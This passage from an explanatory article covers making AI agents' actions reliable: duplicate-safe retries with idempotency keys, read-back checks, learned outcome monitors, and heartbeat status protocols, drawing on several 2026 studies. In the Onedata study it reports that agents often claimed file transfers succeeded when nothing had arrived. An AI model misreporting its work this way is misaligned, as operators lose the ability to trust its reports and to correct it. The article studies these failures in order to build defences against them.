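2. It classifies the response. A success or a definite failure ends the procedure, while a timeout or other unclear response leads to a check.
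3. It waits briefly and reads the payment records, which changes nothing.
4. If the payment is there, it reports success. If the answer is unknown, it waits and checks again. If the payment is missing, it sends the request again with the same key.

Because the key includes the time, the retailer can make the same payment again next month. But if it deliberately makes two identical payments within the same short period, they share a key and the service carries out only one.

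The published procedure also doesn't check the postcondition after a success response, so it would miss half-finished operations that return a success code, even though the researchers list these among the failures they want to handle. Checking after every response would catch them but would add one read per action.

Tests of the wrapper used Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% when the agent had to activate a customer's account, and from 76% to 20% when it had to record an invoice. Task success rose from 64% to 100% on the account task and from 96% to 100% on the invoice task.

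The comparison favours the wrapper because the researchers told the unassisted agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Their success measure also doesn't catch some repeated actions. Every customer run with the wrapper counted as a success, although a fifth of those runs contained one.

In a separate test on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, with duplicates in 20%. With the full wrapper, the figures were 72% and 28%. The difference may be due to chance, but most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

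### Requests that take effect late

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran a much larger test with nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In 25,930 runs on simulated services, software compared each agent's actions with a record of what had taken effect. The rate at which the six strongest models made duplicates varied widely with the fault.

| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
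|---|---|
| The action worked, but the confirmation never arrived | 0.5% |
| The request was still in progress after the timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

These models usually looked up the result before retrying. This works when only the confirmation is missing, but if the request is still in progress, there is no result to find yet. A duplicate delivery produces no error, so the agent has no reason to look.

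Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of late requests. Suppose that when the first request has failed, an agent always completes the task by retrying within time $T$. Let $\lambda$ be the delay before a completed action shows up in the records, and suppose that the first request actually takes effect after a time $\delta$, where

$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

Before retrying, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the request had failed, so it retries and the action happens twice.

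If the service guarantees a maximum processing time $\Delta$, the agent can wait for $\Delta + \lambda$ and then check the system's state. When requests took effect after 90 seconds, a wrapper that waited 60 seconds got 43% of runs right, and one that waited 120 seconds got 99% right. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour got only 84% of runs right, and the average run took 50 minutes.

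Some agents waited without help from a wrapper, but all 123 that waited at least a minute before retrying a late request still made a duplicate. Nearly all of them had allowed time for the records to update, but not for the request itself to finish.

Keys were better at preventing duplicates. When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a late request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

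Models can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a second, invalid key. The model reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when they labelled the invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they labelled it "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose correctly. A harness can avoid the problem by creating one key for each intended action and replacing any key the model supplies on a retry.

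The strongest models in Li's tests duplicated about 30% of the affected actions when they could look up the result, compared with 13% when they had no look-up and usually asked a human operator. An incomplete look-up can lead to more duplicates by giving the agent a reason not to ask.

### Learning what a normal result looks like

*Outcome Monitors* presents a check that learns its rules from past responses, so nobody has to write them by hand. For each tool, a program keeps patterns that held in every response it studied, provided it saw enough examples. The patterns include:

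- a field that is always present, or always contains the same type of data
- a field that repeats part of the request, such as a flight number
- a number that is always positive
- a text field with only a few possible values
- a number that follows from another by a fixed linear formula
- a date that never comes before another date

When a new result breaks a rule, the monitor passes the result to the agent unchanged and adds a note with the broken rule and a list of tools that might provide the same information. For example, when a weather tool returned the temperature as text instead of a whole number, the note listed a second forecast tool. The agent can ignore the note.

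The researchers corrupted tool results in 80 tasks and tested four models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The completion rate rose from 10.9% without the monitor to 28.1% with it. After receiving a note, the agents switched to a listed alternative in 48.6% of cases, called some other tool in 33.5%, retried the same tool in 14.0% and made no further calls in 3.9%.

The list of alternatives seems to matter more than the diagnosis. In another experiment, a general warning alone raised completion by less than one percentage point, and adding the list raised it by another 11.4 points.

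On clean synthetic workflows, the monitor raised false alarms on 1.39% of results. Across 114 pairs of clean runs, the agents completed 74 tasks with the monitor and 74 without it. Five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it.

The researchers also tried the method on 53,078 recorded real responses from 427 public tools. They learned the rules from some responses and tested them on others. The monitor flagged 0.80% of the test responses, including one that was marked as successful but contained an airport service's error message. The researchers didn't investigate every flag, so the 0.80% is neither a false-alarm rate nor a failure rate. No agent took part, so the test didn't measure recovery either.

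The monitor did worse when someone who hadn't seen its rules modelled faults on real incidents. It detected about 46% of these faults and mostly missed corruption inside plausible text. It would probably also miss the retailer's misleading log search, because the search returned an empty list, which is a normal answer.

### Files that never arrived

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, studied agents on a live service called Onedata, which connects independently run storage sites. An agent had 30 seconds to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. Seven models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 5, each made eight attempts while the service was working normally.

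The file arrived in time in 33 of these 56 trials. In 21 of the 23 trials where it didn't, the agent reported success, and in 20 of those 21 it had read something back first.

| What the agent had read before reporting success | Trials |
|---|---|
| The target site, which held nothing | 6 |
| The transfer job's status, which showed that the service had accepted the job | 5 |
| The file at the target site, after the deadline had passed | 5 |
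| The total size of the parent folder, which was above zero | 4 |
| Nothing | 1 |

These mistakes need different remedies. The agents that read the job status or the folder total needed a better read-back. The six that looked in the right place and found nothing already had the evidence, so a program that compares the reading with the goal would have helped more. The five late files had really arrived, and the reports were wrong only about the deadline. (Another table in the paper counts four late arrivals.)

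In 19 of the 23 failures, the file never arrived because the agent hadn't requested a valid transfer. Some models gave the site's display name where Onedata needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call but transferred nothing, and its health status stayed green.

A green status meant that the service's components were working, regardless of where the file was. The researchers measured how misleading this could be by comparing several rules for accepting a task as complete. They also ran 56 trials with an added 35-second transfer delay, which made every copy miss the deadline.

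| Accept the task if... | Failures accepted, normal service (of 23) | Successes not accepted (of 33) | Failures accepted, added delay (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports success | 21 | 9 | 37 |
| No call fails and health is green | 14 | 1 | 47 |
| A model that reads the transcript agrees | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| One reading at the time of the report shows the required state | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model that read transcripts avoided false acceptances largely because it accepted only what it could confirm. On a second task, in which agents had to delete a file from every site, it accepted none of the 40 successful deletions.

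In the researchers' own method, an operator specifies the file, the target site, the expected size in bytes and the deadline before the agent starts. A program outside the agent's session then reads the state every three seconds. If a reading shows the right size by the deadline, the task counts as fulfilled. A file that arrives later counts as a missed deadline, and a failed reading never counts as success.

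This method has no errors in the comparison only because the researchers used its verdicts as the correct answers. A single reading at the time of the report did almost as well for copying, so the agents' main problem there was what they read and how they interpreted it. A single reading was much less reliable for deletion, missing 9 of 16 failures.

The researchers then had the program accept or reject each agent's report of completion. If the agent hadn't ordered a valid transfer, the system sent the agent back with the correct identifier. If the service was slow, the system waited. All 56 copying tasks under normal conditions eventually succeeded, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. With the added delay, 53 of 56 files arrived after the deadline, and the other three tasks were marked "unverified". Later readings did not contradict any of the 109 accepted completions. For the two models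 with recorded charges, the extra attempts and checks raised model costs by 5% to 17%.

Telling agents the exact condition and deadline also reduced failures, from 23 to 8 out of 56. The agents still reported six of those eight failures as complete, so their reports remained unreliable.

The program isn't fully independent, because it reads the same kind of service data as the agent's tools. It also checks only the file's size, so a corrupted file of the right size would pass.

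### What a read-back must specify

"Check that it worked" leaves too much to the agent. A useful read-back specifies four things:

- **Which object.** The caller should fix its identifier before the action. A folder's total size can't confirm the arrival of one file.
- **Which property.** The check needs an expected value, such as 4,096 bytes at the target site. Job status is a different property.
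- **From which source.** The evidence should come from the system that holds the result and not from the agent's account. *StateAct* (2026) uses a separate checker that sees only the task and the machine. It rejects evidence found only in a side file that the agent created itself.
- **At what time.** The reading must come late enough for the action to have taken effect and for the records to show it, but before the deadline or the next step that depends on it.

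For the retailer's backup, the instruction could be: "After the backup job ends and before the deletion, query the storage provider to confirm that the new copy of db-4471 exists, and compare its row counts with the original's." If the query gets no response, the result is unknown and the agent shouldn't delete anything. A test restore would be stronger evidence, since a copy can have the right number of rows and still be unusable.

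The benefit of these checks also depends on the model. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), postcondition checks reduced incorrect final claims by about 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs. The GPT model in the study did not benefit because it already reported its results cautiously.

### Watching the agent from outside

An agent can also crash after sending a payment but before checking the result. Its last status message may still read "working", so another component has to detect that it has stopped.

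*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for reporting an agent's status. The protocol is a working draft, and the paper reports no tests of how well it works. Each agent regularly sends a short message, called a heartbeat, to a status server. If the server receives nothing for 2.5 times the agreed interval (25 seconds for a 10-second interval), it marks the agent as unreachable. The server should keep the last known task status visible but mark it as stale.

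A heartbeat can continue while the work has stopped, for example if a separate part of the program sends it. The draft therefore includes an optional progress counter that the agent raises after each step. If the counter hasn't moved for a set time while a task is supposed to be running, the server marks the agent as stalled. An agent that keeps repeating a useless tool call would still raise the counter, though an optional limit on the task's duration could catch it.

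Other components can report on the agent too. A supervisor program can report a crash, which overrides the agent's own status until the agent sends a new message. If a safety filter or a human operator quarantines the agent, the agent can't lift the quarantine itself. When another agent reports that its calls to this one keep timing out, the server shows that report beside this agent's own "healthy" status so an operator can see the conflict.

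These rules cover the agent's condition but not the result of its work. The server can mark an overdue task as timed out, but it doesn't verify tasks the agent reports as completed. If the retailer's agent crashes after the payment request, the status server can alert an engineer, who still has to look up the payment under its original key before anyone pays again.
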